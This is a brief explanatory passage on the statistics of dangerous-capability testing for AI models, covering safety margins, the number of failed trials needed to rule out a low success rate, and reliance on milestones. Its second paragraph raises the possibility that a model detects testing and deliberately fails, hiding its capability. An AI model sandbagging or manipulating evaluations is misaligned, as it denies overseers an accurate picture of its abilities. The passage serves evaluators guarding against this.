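Suppose that the log-odds of success on a dangerous task rise by 2 a year. The next test is three months away, safeguards take six months to install, and better prompts or tools could add another 1.5 to the log-odds. The log-odds could then rise by 2 × 0.75 + 1.5 = 3 before the safeguards are in place. If a 10% success rate would be unacceptable, the developer has to act when the rate reaches about 0.55%. A model with that success rate would fail all of 100 independent attempts 58% of the time. Ruling out a 0.55% success rate with 95% confidence would take about 540 failures in a row, which is rarely practical for long tasks. Evaluators will therefore usually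 have to base the decision to act on milestones, or on easier versions of the task that models sometimes complete.

This calculation assumes that the model performs as well as it can. Anthropic warns in its 2026 policy that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. If a model fails on purpose, more attempts under the same conditions will produce more failures, and the upper limit calculated from them will be too low. Evaluators who suspect this need other evidence, such as whether brief training on the task produces a skill the model had never shown.
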